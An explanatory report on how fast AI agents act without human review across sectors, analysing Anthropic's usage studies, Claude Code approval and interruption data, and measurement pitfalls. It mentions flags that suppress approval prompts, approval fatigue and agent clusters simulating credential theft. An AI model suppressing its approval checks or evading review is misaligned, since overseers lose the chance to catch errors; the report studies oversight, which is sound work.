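# Where AI agents acting without human review are spreading fastest: the evidence by sector

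## What counts as unsupervised, and three ways to measure growth

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. An agent with access to a shop's email account, for example, can send a customer an apology for a late parcel, whereas a chatbot can only draft one for somebody else to send. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts the tools into three groups: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers, contact sales leads and place trades, and in some of this work nobody reviews an action before it happens. It is hard to say in which sectors such unsupervised action is growing fastest, because "unsupervised"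 and "fastest" can each mean several things.

The field has not agreed on a definition of "agent", as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes. That study, by the company that makes the Claude models, uses roughly the definition above. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses a stricter one, under which the model must control the workflow, recognise when the work is complete and correct its own actions where needed, so a simple chatbot does not qualify. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* introduces a longer study in which an expert group compares the definitions in use. Two counts of "agents" may therefore differ because they define the term differently.

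When nobody reviews an agent's action before it takes effect, people discover any error late, through a complaint or an audit, or never. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, similarly says that people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm when agents act on their own.

### Where a person can check

An online shop that uses an agent to handle refunds could oversee it in several ways, or not at all. A clerk could approve each use of a tool (a "tool call") before it happens, or follow a live log and interrupt if needed. The clerk could instead leave the agent alone all day and review the finished refunds before the payment file goes to the bank. A manager could also check a sample on Friday, after the money has gone.

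In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe the clerk who must approve as a gate, because nothing comes out without her, and the clerk watching the log as a switch, because the process runs by default and she can redirect it. Older scales of automation place these two roles next to each other. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. In an influential later version, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the clerk is away, no refunds go out at level 5, while all of them do at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those two levels.

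Their test for timing is whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect. The five o'clock reading passes despite the hours of delay, but Friday's sample fails, although it may improve next week's refunds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents, saying that an agent that asks after an irreversible act has notified the person but given them no control.

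An action is unsupervised, or unreviewed, then, if it takes effect before any person has approved or checked it. A human is "in the loop" if a person approves, steers or checks the agent's work at some point before it takes effect. Several arrangements that people call oversight still leave individual actions unreviewed by this standard:

- Limits set in advance. A $50 cap shapes every refund, but nobody has looked at the particular refund of $40.
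- Approval of a plan. Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single call.
- Review of totals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this being "over the loop" and notes that it scales well but reveals harm to individuals late.
- Checks by a second AI model, which may well catch errors but involve no person.

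Live watching is hard to classify. If the agent issues ten refunds a minute while the clerk has the log open on a second screen, she has reviewed only those she saw in time to stop. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action. That seems a reasonable view of safety, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly supports it. It holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, and recommends approval points matched to an action's risk and reversibility, together with monitoring and batch review. But comparing sectors requires a count, and readiness to intervene is very hard to count from outside.

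The opposite problem is that some actions are reviewed in name only. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it has become. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. A tally of unreviewed actions therefore understates how much agents do without real scrutiny, because it leaves out actions that people approved with little attention.

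Whether work counts as unsupervised also depends on the unit being counted. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed developers and distinguished four forms of oversight: limits set beforehand, joint planning, monitoring in real time, and review once the agent has finished. With code, review of the finished work often happens before anything takes effect. An agent may edit forty files in a private copy without asking, and a developer then reads the combined change before adding it to the product. The developer has reviewed the one change that reaches customers, but not each of the forty edits as the agent made it. Anyone reporting a figure for unreviewed work therefore has to state whether it counts tool calls, finished changes or closed cases.

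### Automated, delegated, autonomous, unreviewed

People often use these four words as if they were interchangeable. Suppose a customer reports that a $40 kettle arrived broken.

A refund is *automated* if software does the work a clerk would otherwise do. A fixed rule that repays every claim under $50 is automated, though it involves no AI. The refund is *delegated* if somebody hands over the whole task instead of working through it with the model. Anthropic's usage studies call these two classes "automation" and "augmentation", so their "automation" is closer to delegation than to the everyday meaning of the word. The handling is *autonomous* to the extent that the system chooses and revises its own steps. An agent that reads the complaint, examines the photograph, looks up the order and chooses a refund over a replacement has a good deal of autonomy, while the fixed rule has none. The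 refund is *unreviewed* if no person looked at it before the money moved, however it was handled.

Suppose two agents investigate the claim in the same way and settle on the same $40. One drafts the refund and places it in a queue, where a clerk reads it and presses "pay", while the other issues the payment itself. Both are automated, delegated and autonomous, but only the second acts unreviewed. An unreviewed action doesn't require autonomy or much delegation, either. The fixed rule pays unreviewed with no autonomy at all. A clerk who works out the amount together with a model, then lets it send the confirmation email unread, has delegated very little but still produced one unreviewed action.

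A single setting may be the only difference between an agent that drafts and one that pays. Stein stresses that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it, not on which tools it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and from what its tools permit. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with dozens of tools may ask before every action. The paper grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The "approver" label is easy to misread, because at that level the agent asks only in specified risky situations, and most of what it does may already be unreviewed.

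OpenAI advises companies to keep people involved in large refunds, cancelled orders and payments until they are confident the agent is reliable. A shop that follows this advice has the agent draft refunds at first and later lets it pay them. On the day the shop makes that change, unreviewed payments jump from zero, while the number of agents, tools and refunds stays the same. Coding agents have a similar setting, usually called auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) lists related controls, including permission modes, lists of allowed and forbidden actions, and flags that suppress approval prompts.

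### Volume and the unreviewed share

The amount of unreviewed action in a domain is the product of two numbers:

**unreviewed actions = all agent actions in the domain × the share that nobody reviews**

The unreviewed share is one minus the review rate. *READY or Not* (2026) uses this relation for company agents whose finished work either goes through without review or is sent to a person.

The number of unreviewed actions is the total volume multiplied by the unreviewed share, so its growth factor (the later amount divided by the earlier one) is the product of their growth factors. For example, a domain might have 100 million agent actions a month, of which 75%, or 75 million, are unreviewed. If volume grows fourfold to 400 million over the next year and the unreviewed share falls to 60%, there will be 240 million unreviewed actions. That is 3.2 times as many (4 × 60/75), even though a larger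 share is reviewed. To keep unreviewed actions at 75 million, the unreviewed share would have to fall to 18.75%. Reviewed actions would grow from 25 million to 160 million, so people would be checking more than six times as many actions as before, while the number they don't check would still rise by 165 million.

Unreviewed actions can also increase without growth in use. If volume stays at 100 million actions but the unreviewed share rises from 20% to 60% because users switch on auto-approve, unreviewed actions triple.

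The multiplication is valid only if both numbers refer to the same thing. A share of tool calls cannot be applied to customer cases, and a share found among one company's users may not hold for another company's.

### Three readings of "growing fastest"

Labour statisticians have long had the same difficulty measuring job growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections concepts* illustrates it with two made-up occupations. One grows from 3.5 million jobs to 3.6 million, a gain of 100,000 jobs, or about 3%. The other grows from 13,000 to 20,000, a gain of 7,000 jobs, or 54%. Either could top a list of the fastest-growing occupations, depending on whether the list ranks them by jobs added or by percentage growth.

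A third way to measure the growth of agents is by the change in each sector's share of the total, because many usage studies publish only shares. The invented figures below show millions of unreviewed actions a month as the total doubles from 1,000 million to 2,000 million.

| Sector | Before | After | Added volume | Share of total | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 1,100 | **+500** | 60% → 55% | 1.8 |
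| Customer service | 100 | 400 | +300 | **10% → 20%** | 4 |
| Trading | 1 | 20 | +19 | 0.1% → 1% | **20** |
| Everything else | 299 | 480 | +181 | 29.9% → 24% | 1.6 |

Coding adds the most unreviewed actions, customer service gains the most share, and trading has the highest growth factor, so each could accurately be called the fastest-growing sector.

The best measure depends on the purpose. Added volume suits a reader concerned with the number of unchecked errors, though it is only a rough guide because errors are not equally common or equally serious everywhere. The growth factor gives the earliest warning that a practice is taking hold in a new place, but it is also the least robust of the three measures. If trading had started at 2 million actions instead of 1 million, a difference that a small sample could easily miss, its growth factor would halve to 10 while its added volume would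 hardly change. Factors from periods of different lengths also need converting before they can be compared, since doubling every three months means a sixteenfold rise over a year.

Shares mislead in a different way. They always sum to 100%, so when one sector's share rises, another's must fall, even if every sector is growing. In the table, coding's share falls by five percentage points while coding adds 500 million unreviewed actions, as many as all the other rows combined. Readers can't detect that growth from a study that reports only shares unless they also know the total.

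### What each kind of source can measure

Most of the available evidence is about the volume of agent activity, and much less is about the share that nobody reviews.

Usage logs come closest to a direct count of actions. AI companies record what people type into their products and what other firms' software sends to their models through the API. The text around an action often indicates whether a person is involved. However, the logs don't show what happens outside the company's own systems. As Anthropic acknowledges, an agent that looks autonomous in the logs may have a human reviewer in the customer's software. Each company's logs also cover only its own models.

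Counts of tools draw on public collections of MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents through a common open standard, the Model Context Protocol. These counts indicate what developers want agents to be able to do, and downloads give a rough idea of popularity. Stein notes that a download does not show whether any agent calls the tool. It also doesn't show whether the agent must ask permission first, which depends on configuration. Traffic data, such as the amount of text passing through marketplaces for models or the number of agent visits to websites, can cover many companies. But a request to a website looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

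Public records provide better evidence of review. A code repository can keep each proposed change with the names of those who commented on it, approved it and merged it, so a researcher can at least see whether a review was recorded. This works mainly for software developed in public. Researchers can use surveys to reach banks and hospitals whose records are private, and to ask directly whether anyone checks the agent's work. But respondents may not know, or may be thinking of a chatbot rather than an agent. Stein finds that user surveys often fail to separate the two.

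Vendors' claims need the most care. Companies that sell customer service agents often advertise a resolution rate, the share of cases they count as closed by AI without staff, which is easy to mistake for the unreviewed share. Zhu and Cai accept companies' own records as evidence that a product exists and of how the company tested it, but list incomplete denominators among the usual gaps in those records. If 100 customers write in and the agent attempts 50 of the cases and closes 40, the vendor can correctly report a rate of 80% of attempted cases or 40% of all cases.

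## The Anthropic Economic Index: automated and collaborative use of Claude

Since early 2025 Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and companies use its Claude models. Two of its findings are relevant to unreviewed action. Anthropic found that 77% of business use through the API in August 2025 followed patterns it calls automation. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2026 report, added that sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. Neither finding measures whether people review Claude's work, because of how Anthropic produces the numbers.

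### From a conversation to a label

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2025) began the series, and the main steps have stayed the same. Anthropic starts by drawing a sample. For the January 2026 report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), it took a million random conversations from Claude.ai, its chat product, and a million records from the API, all from one week in November 2025. The API sample covers only calls that customers send directly to Anthropic, so it excludes those made through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. The index does not cover the use of other companies' models.

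A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, while an API record is a single prompt and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, because nothing links an API request to earlier ones.

Claude then reads each anonymised transcript and answers a fixed set of questions about it. One question is which task the transcript fits in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. A chat about how to answer a shopper's query might match the entry for answering customers' questions about products, prices, availability or credit terms. The match describes the work, and the person doing it may have a different job. Anthropic's researchers see only totals, and they leave out any task with fewer than 15 transcripts to protect privacy.

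Claude also sorts each record into one of five interaction types, two of which Anthropic counts as automation and three as augmentation. The dataset that accompanies the paper by Handa and colleagues and the later reports includes February 2026 counts by country. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has 4,704 sampled Claude.ai conversations.

| Interaction type | What the user does | Class | Conversations |
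|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with minimal back-and-forth | Automation | 1,533 |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends feedback as needed | Automation | 438 |
| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Augmentation | 1,487 |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation | 904 |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation | 197 |
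| None of these | | Neither | 145 |

The rows add up to 42% automation, 55% augmentation and 3% neither. "Translate this document" is directive. "Edit this email", followed by "make it more casual", is a feedback loop. Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration because the user replies in both, but feedback loops count as automation and task iteration counts as augmentation. If Claude had classified a quarter of the UAE's task iterations as feedback loops, the automation share would have been 50%.

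The labels describe how the user and the model interact but do not record whether anyone checks the result, so the automation share does not measure the share of results that go unreviewed.

The Index's automation figures also don't measure autonomy. Anthropic counts a request to translate a paragraph into French as highly automated, even though the model has little to decide.

### The two series

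The API figures begin in August 2025. The Claude.ai figures go back to January of that year.

| Sample | Claude.ai, automated | Claude.ai, augmented | API, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | no data |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% |
| February 2026 | about 44% | 53% | lower, size not stated |

The February figure for augmentation on Claude.ai comes from PPC Land, a marketing trade publication that covered the March report. The 44% beside it is based on the assumption that about 3% of conversations still fit neither category, as in November.

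On Claude.ai, automated use rose by eight percentage points in the first seven months, then fell by half that amount over the next three. Most of the change came from directive use, which rose from 27% of conversations to 39% and then fell to 32%. Anthropic concluded in January 2026 that the underlying trend was still towards automation, but that the August figure had overstated its speed. With the February figure included, automated use rose by about three points over thirteen months, which is a weak trend.

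Each recent sample contains a million conversations, so random error is tiny and matters far less than changes in the product, the users and the classifier. Between August and November 2025, Anthropic gave Claude.ai persistent memory and the ability to create files, which it thinks may have encouraged people to work with the model step by step. It also replaced the model that assigns the labels, Claude Sonnet 4, with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the effect of such replacements as modest, but most rows of the table differ by only a few points.

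The mix of users also changes. People who signed up at least six months earlier are 8.7 percentage points less likely to use Claude directively, according to PPC Land's account of the February data. An influx of new users should therefore raise the automation share even if nobody changes their habits. The February sample included such an influx because it overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements. It also overlapped with student holidays in several countries, and coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations.

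In November, directive use made up 64% of API records and 32% of Claude.ai conversations. Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because a user's correction on Claude.ai belongs to the same conversation, while on the API it arrives as a separate record and can look like a new instruction.

Anthropic also found that Claude.ai users give Claude more autonomy on average than API customers do. For example, a company whose software sends Claude ten thousand emails to sort has automated almost all of the work, but Claude makes only one small decision per email. Claude judged 49% of the API tasks successful, compared with 67% on Claude.ai. Checking Claude's work is therefore more valuable on the API, but the index cannot show whether anyone does it.

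### The fall in API automation

Anthropic reports that automation "decreased sharply" in the API data for February 2026. The main text gives no cause for the fall, and its size is shown only in an appendix chart. The fall is harder to interpret because Anthropic writes in the introduction that augmentation on the API rose only slightly.

Automation, augmentation and the unclassified remainder have to add up to 100%. If automation fell sharply while augmentation rose only slightly, most of the difference must have gone to records that fit none of the five types. To illustrate with made-up figures, if automation dropped from 75% to 60% and augmentation rose from 22% to 25%, the remainder would grow from 3% to 15%. Otherwise, Anthropic may have used "sharply" or "slightly" loosely.

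Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could produce this pattern. Anthropic includes Claude Code traffic in the API sample and notes that it has grown to a large share of it. When a developer types one request, the agent reads a file, changes it, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again, calling the model at each step. A record from the middle of that chain may consist of a test result as input and a file edit as output. No person is directing, iterating or learning in that record, so a classifier looking for those patterns may well find none.

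Other Claude Code records would raise the share of use counted as augmentation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. When a developer keeps returning with new decisions, the exchange resembles task iteration, which the Index counts as augmentation.

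A change in the mix of traffic can substantially change the overall automated share, even if nobody works differently. For example, if ordinary API traffic were 80% automated and Claude Code traffic 40%, the overall share would fall from 76% to 64% as Claude Code grew from 10% to 40% of the sample.

The available figures limit how much this can explain, however. Computer and mathematical tasks (mostly coding) made up 44% of API traffic in August and 46% in November. Anthropic reports that their share rose 14% between August and February. This must be a relative increase, because the matching 18% drop on Claude.ai would be impossibly large in percentage points. Coding therefore reached roughly 50% of API traffic in February. That four-point rise since November cannot by itself lower the automation share by more than four points. For a sharp fall, Claude Code must also have displaced other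 coding traffic, such as calls from other companies' programming tools, or its small calls must have been classified outside coding. Both are plausible, and Anthropic notes that the small calls scatter across many task categories.

Companies may also have started to involve people more, but the report contains no evidence of this. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, an explanation Anthropic does not offer in the report's main text. The inflow of Claude Code is the best-supported explanation, since Anthropic documents both the inflow and the splitting of jobs into fragments. Testing it properly would require recomputing the February share without Claude Code.

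If the inflow caused the fall in the automated share, the fall does not show that people are taking back control. Unreviewed steps might even have increased, because the fragments not labelled as automation come from an agent working between two human messages. The number of automated records may also have grown while their share fell, if API traffic rose fast enough.

### Growth by kind of work

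The clearest shift in the index is coding moving from chat to the API. On Claude.ai, computer and mathematical tasks peaked at 40% of conversations in March 2025 and fell to 34% by November. The March 2026 report gives 35% for February, but Anthropic calculated that figure with a newer edition of the occupation codes, so it is not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. The share rose on the API, where one record in ten in November concerned a single task, modifying software to correct errors.

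Anthropic expects this migration to bring changes for programmers sooner because, it argues, API workflows are far more likely to be directive and have less need for a human in the loop. But the same report shows a fall in API automation, which is in tension with that argument. The migration is still worth taking seriously, however the records are labelled, because when a coding task moves from chat to Claude Code, an agent starts to perform actions that a person used to perform. Someone who gets code from a chat window usually has to copy it into a file and run it, while Claude Code edits the file and runs the program itself.

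Office and administrative tasks also grew as a share of API traffic, from 10% in August 2025 to 13% in November, a factor of 1.3 in three months. Anthropic lists requests such as analysing emails and drafting replies (0.28% of API traffic), building and maintaining invoice systems (0.24%), sorting emails under set labels (0.23%) and managing calendars (0.16%).

The better-known finding about sales and trading lacks both. To look for emerging patterns in the February data, Anthropic kept the O*NET tasks that appeared at least 300 times and had at least doubled since the previous report. It then highlighted two groups of API use:

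- Business sales and outreach, which covers preparing sales material, researching whether a company is a promising lead, adding to customer data and drafting cold emails.
- Automated trading and market operations, which covers monitoring markets or positions, proposing specific investments and informing traders of market conditions.

A task could pass the filter by growing from 150 records to 300, which is 0.03% of a sample of a million. Chance would almost never produce such a jump if the records were independent, but API records aren't. One company that launches a lead-research product can send thousands of near-identical calls in a week, and the whole category would appear to have doubled. "At least doubled" is also the condition for passing the filter, so the true factor could be 2.1 or 10. Anthropic doesn't give the starting share or the later one in the text.

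There is a partial baseline for sales. In November 2025, Anthropic found that generating personalised cold sales emails to businesses made up 0.47% of API traffic. That figure comes from a grouping of similar requests, not from O*NET tasks, so it can't be combined directly with the February finding. As a rough guide, doubling it would bring cold emails to just under 1%, a gain of about half a percentage point. Coding's gain over the same months was probably several times larger. There is no baseline for trading, so its doubling could involve very little traffic.

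None of the three trading activities Anthropic names involves placing an order. Monitoring and informing consist of reading and reporting, and a person may well consider a proposed investment before any money is invested. In sales, the API log ends with the draft of a cold email, which does no harm until a person or a program sends it. PPC Land says people are largely absent from individual interactions in both kinds of work, but Anthropic did not measure that. The finding is good evidence that developers were using Claude for sales and trading in early 2026, but weak evidence about whether agents there act without human review.

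Anthropic describes customer service tasks as prevalent in its API data, but the index doesn't give a growth rate for them. One example is automated support for payment and billing problems. Anthropic says these tasks make customer service representatives one of the more exposed occupations. Some customer service work also happens in chat. Management tasks rose from 3% to 5% of Claude.ai traffic between reports, partly because people asked Claude to help them respond to customers.

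### Autonomy in Claude Code and in chat

Anthropic changed its method again for its June 2026 report, explaining that long agentic sessions had displaced many simple conversations and that chat transcripts no longer captured how people use Claude. It replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to group chat with Cowork, an agent for office work launched in January. The report's main text contains no overall automation share, so the two series above stop in February.

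The report instead focuses on autonomy, meaning how much Claude gets to decide. Claude rates each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations, translations and short factual answers score lowest, because the request largely determines the result. Apps, websites, games and presentations score highest, because making them requires choosing among many possibilities.

Claude Code averages 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork. That gap is large compared with the change in the Claude.ai average, which rose only from 3.38 to 3.41 between November and February, according to PPC Land. The gap holds for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared, and it reaches 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

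Differences in the kind of work explain about a third of the gap. The other two thirds arise because people hand over more of the same work in Claude Code. With blog posts, for example, the median conversation in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Claude Code sessions use Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, 54% of the time, against 10% in chat and Cowork, but the gap is still 0.26 points among conversations that use the cheaper Sonnet.

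These scores deserve some caution. When Anthropic introduced the autonomy measure in January, it compared Claude's ratings of chats with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and checked the API version on internal and synthetic data. Anthropic says the direction of the results is reliable but warns against treating any of them as exact. The measure can support a finding such as a consistent difference across 26 kinds of output.

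The gap implies that people who move from chat to Claude Code delegate differently even when the task stays the same. After a single prompt, the agent makes a whole chain of decisions, so people have fewer chances to correct the work along the way unless they stop the agent or require it to ask permission. They may still read the finished post or code. Anthropic examined interruptions and permission requests separately in its study of tool calls.

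The June report found that quantitative trading, gaming and the design of AI agents are among the uses of Claude Code that gain the most share on weekends. Some of the people building trading programs with Claude are probably hobbyists working in their own time, with no compliance department to review their programs.

### What people do in Cowork

Cowork gives office workers the abilities of Claude Code without the command line. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) used an automated system to sort 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations into 20 kinds of work. The sessions took place from 11 to 31 May 2026.

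| Kind of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Software infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Document processing | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |

The largest category, at 33.4%, includes merging scattered updates into one report, building checklists for new staff and reconciling spreadsheets. It is partly a catch-all because the scheme has no separate categories for finance, marketing or human resources. Agents used in company finance, for example, are counted there along with everything else.

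Half of all sessions fall into the top two categories, which typically produce reports, slides, drafts and trackers. A colleague or client normally reads these, so a human probably checks them at some point, though the study did not measure this. A human check is less certain for a reconciled spreadsheet, because the next person may use the totals without looking at the rows behind them.

Customer support makes up only 0.8% of Cowork use but is prominent on the API, probably because companies that automate support build Claude into their own service software instead of having an employee open a Cowork session for every complaint. Sales appears in both places, so some of it is staff preparing their own pitches and some is software working through lists of leads. An employee who starts a Cowork session is present when the agent begins and may be present when it finishes.

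The study cannot show growth in any of these categories. Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so the sample size does not track total use, and busy hours are underweighted. It also discarded the data from before 11 May because the category shares shifted around that date, in a way that suggested a change in its labelling system rather than in what people were doing. Anthropic plans to publish further figures, and the May shares will then serve as a baseline, which its sales and trading finding lacked.

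## One million agent actions on Anthropic's API, and approval habits in Claude Code

Anthropic's automation shares measure how much work people hand over to Claude but don't show whether anyone checks it. A study Anthropic published in February 2026 comes closer to measuring review. One half covers 998,481 individual tool calls from the API. Claude read each call and judged that a human was in the loop in 73% of them. The other half covers whole sessions in Claude Code, where Anthropic can see when users approve actions and when they interrupt. Experienced users turned off step-by-step approval more often than new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

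### How Claude scored the tool calls

As in the Economic Index, Anthropic could not link API calls into sessions, so it analyzed each call separately. Claude still had access to the context sent with each call, including the customer's standing instructions to the agent and the conversation up to that point.

From this, Claude estimated how complex the task was and whether a person was involved, and it rated the call's risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and a risk of 10 means that it could do substantial harm. Autonomy scores range from low for agents that appear to be following explicit instructions to high for those that appear to operate independently. Anthropic left the levels in between to Claude's general judgment, so the company uses the scores to compare actions and puts little weight on any single score.

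By these estimates, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is the figure to compare with a review rate, because the 80% includes agents whose only safeguard may be restricted permissions, which involve no review of individual actions.

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The share is low partly because agents take many harmless steps before an irreversible one. A support agent might read a complaint, find the order, check the policy and look up the delivery date before it emails the customer. Only one of those five calls would be irreversible, even though the agent would take an irreversible action in every case it handled.

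### Errors in the human involvement figure

Anthropic checked a sample of the labels by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a transcript as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, because many transcripts contain text by a person who isn't directing the work. For example, if a program asks Claude to screen readers' comments, every call includes a human's words. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement. A footnote applies this caveat to the 80% figure, but the error affects the 73% figure at least as much.

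Out of 1,000 calls, Claude would label 730 as having a human in the loop and 270 as having none. If 100 of those 730 labels were wrong, 630 calls (63%) would actually have a human in the loop, leaving 370 without one.

However, review in customers' own systems, which the logs don't show, reduces the number of unreviewed actions. If somebody read the finished work before it was released in 120 of those 370 cases, only 250 calls would be unreviewed, fewer than the 270 that Claude's labels suggested. So 27% is roughly a minimum for calls with no human visible in the transcript, but not for unreviewed actions.

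Involvement "in some way" is also a looser standard than approval before an action takes effect. A developer who types a request and then leaves is arguably involved in the forty edits that follow, but hasn't seen any of them. Actions with this label may therefore include a good deal of unreviewed work.

Some of the calls had no real effect. Anthropic cannot distinguish live use from tests, and it believes that many of the calls that appear to steal data are security evaluations. Automated tests probably run without a human more often than live work does, so excluding them would probably raise the human share.

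These errors partly offset each other, but nobody knows how large they are, and outsiders can't easily rerun the analysis. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage and analysed the results, but Anthropic still collected the data.

### Complexity and domain

Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or autonomously searching for unknown security holes. The share with no visible human was about two and a half times as high on the most complex tasks (33% against 13%). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who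 give agents more freedom. If this pattern persists, unreviewed actions should become more common as people give agents more complex work, even if nobody changes their settings.

Software engineering accounted for 49.7% of the calls, back-office automation for 9.1%, marketing for 4.4%, sales for 4.3%, finance for 4.0% and data analysis for 3.5%. Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports these figures from Anthropic's chart.

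Counting calls gives coding extra weight, as Anthropic acknowledges, because coding agents work in long chains of calls. If fixing a bug takes 50 calls and answering a complaint takes five, one bug and ten complaints produce 100 calls. Coding would account for half of the calls but only one of the eleven jobs. Half is the correct share of agent actions, but it is weak evidence of how many companies use agents for coding or how much of their work the agents do.

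Anthropic's post doesn't give rates of human involvement by domain, which a comparison of sectors needs most. The overall rate of 73% doesn't show whether coding is watched more or less closely than other work. It would be the same if 80% of coding calls and 66% of other calls had a human in the loop, or if 60% of coding calls and 86% of other calls did. The sample also comes from a single period, between late 2025 and early 2026, so it gives no growth rate for any domain.

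### The most autonomous work

Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores within each one. The first five rows below are the clusters it lists for high autonomy, and the last two come from its list of riskier work.

| Cluster of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks that steal credentials | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
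| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending reminders of meetings | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |

A timer or an incoming message can trigger monitoring, reminders and email alerts, so no person needs to be there at the start. Most of this work is dull and low-risk. Agents that triage customer service requests also scored above 6 for autonomy.

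Cryptocurrency trading is the clearest case of agents acting on their own with money. Anthropic's description of the cluster refers to executing trades, whereas the trading tasks in the Economic Index only involved watching markets and proposing investments. But Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and it doesn't report how many calls the cluster contains. It also removes clusters from too few customers, so a practice confined to a handful of trading firms would not appear in the data.

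### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a session from start to finish. It divides sessions into turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months Anthropic examined. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suspects that new users brought the figure down, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

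Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides a partial check from outside Anthropic, using Claude Code records from companies that use Jellyfish's software. The median session lasted one minute, while the longest 0.1% lasted 94 minutes or more. But long runs don't necessarily contain many actions. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

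Step-by-step approval was the default in Claude Code at the time. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the beginning. The increase is probably partly due to people changing their habits and partly due to enthusiasts making up a larger share of users at higher session counts.

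Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run, monitor it, and step in when something goes wrong.

### Does monitoring replace approval?

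The two trends are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it. Anthropic's post gives both rates by user experience, but not the interruption rate in auto-approved sessions. More than half of experienced users' sessions may still require some approval, and the extra interruptions could come from those. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic notes. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, but under auto-approve they can only interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise because they replace refusals, even if users aren't paying more attention.

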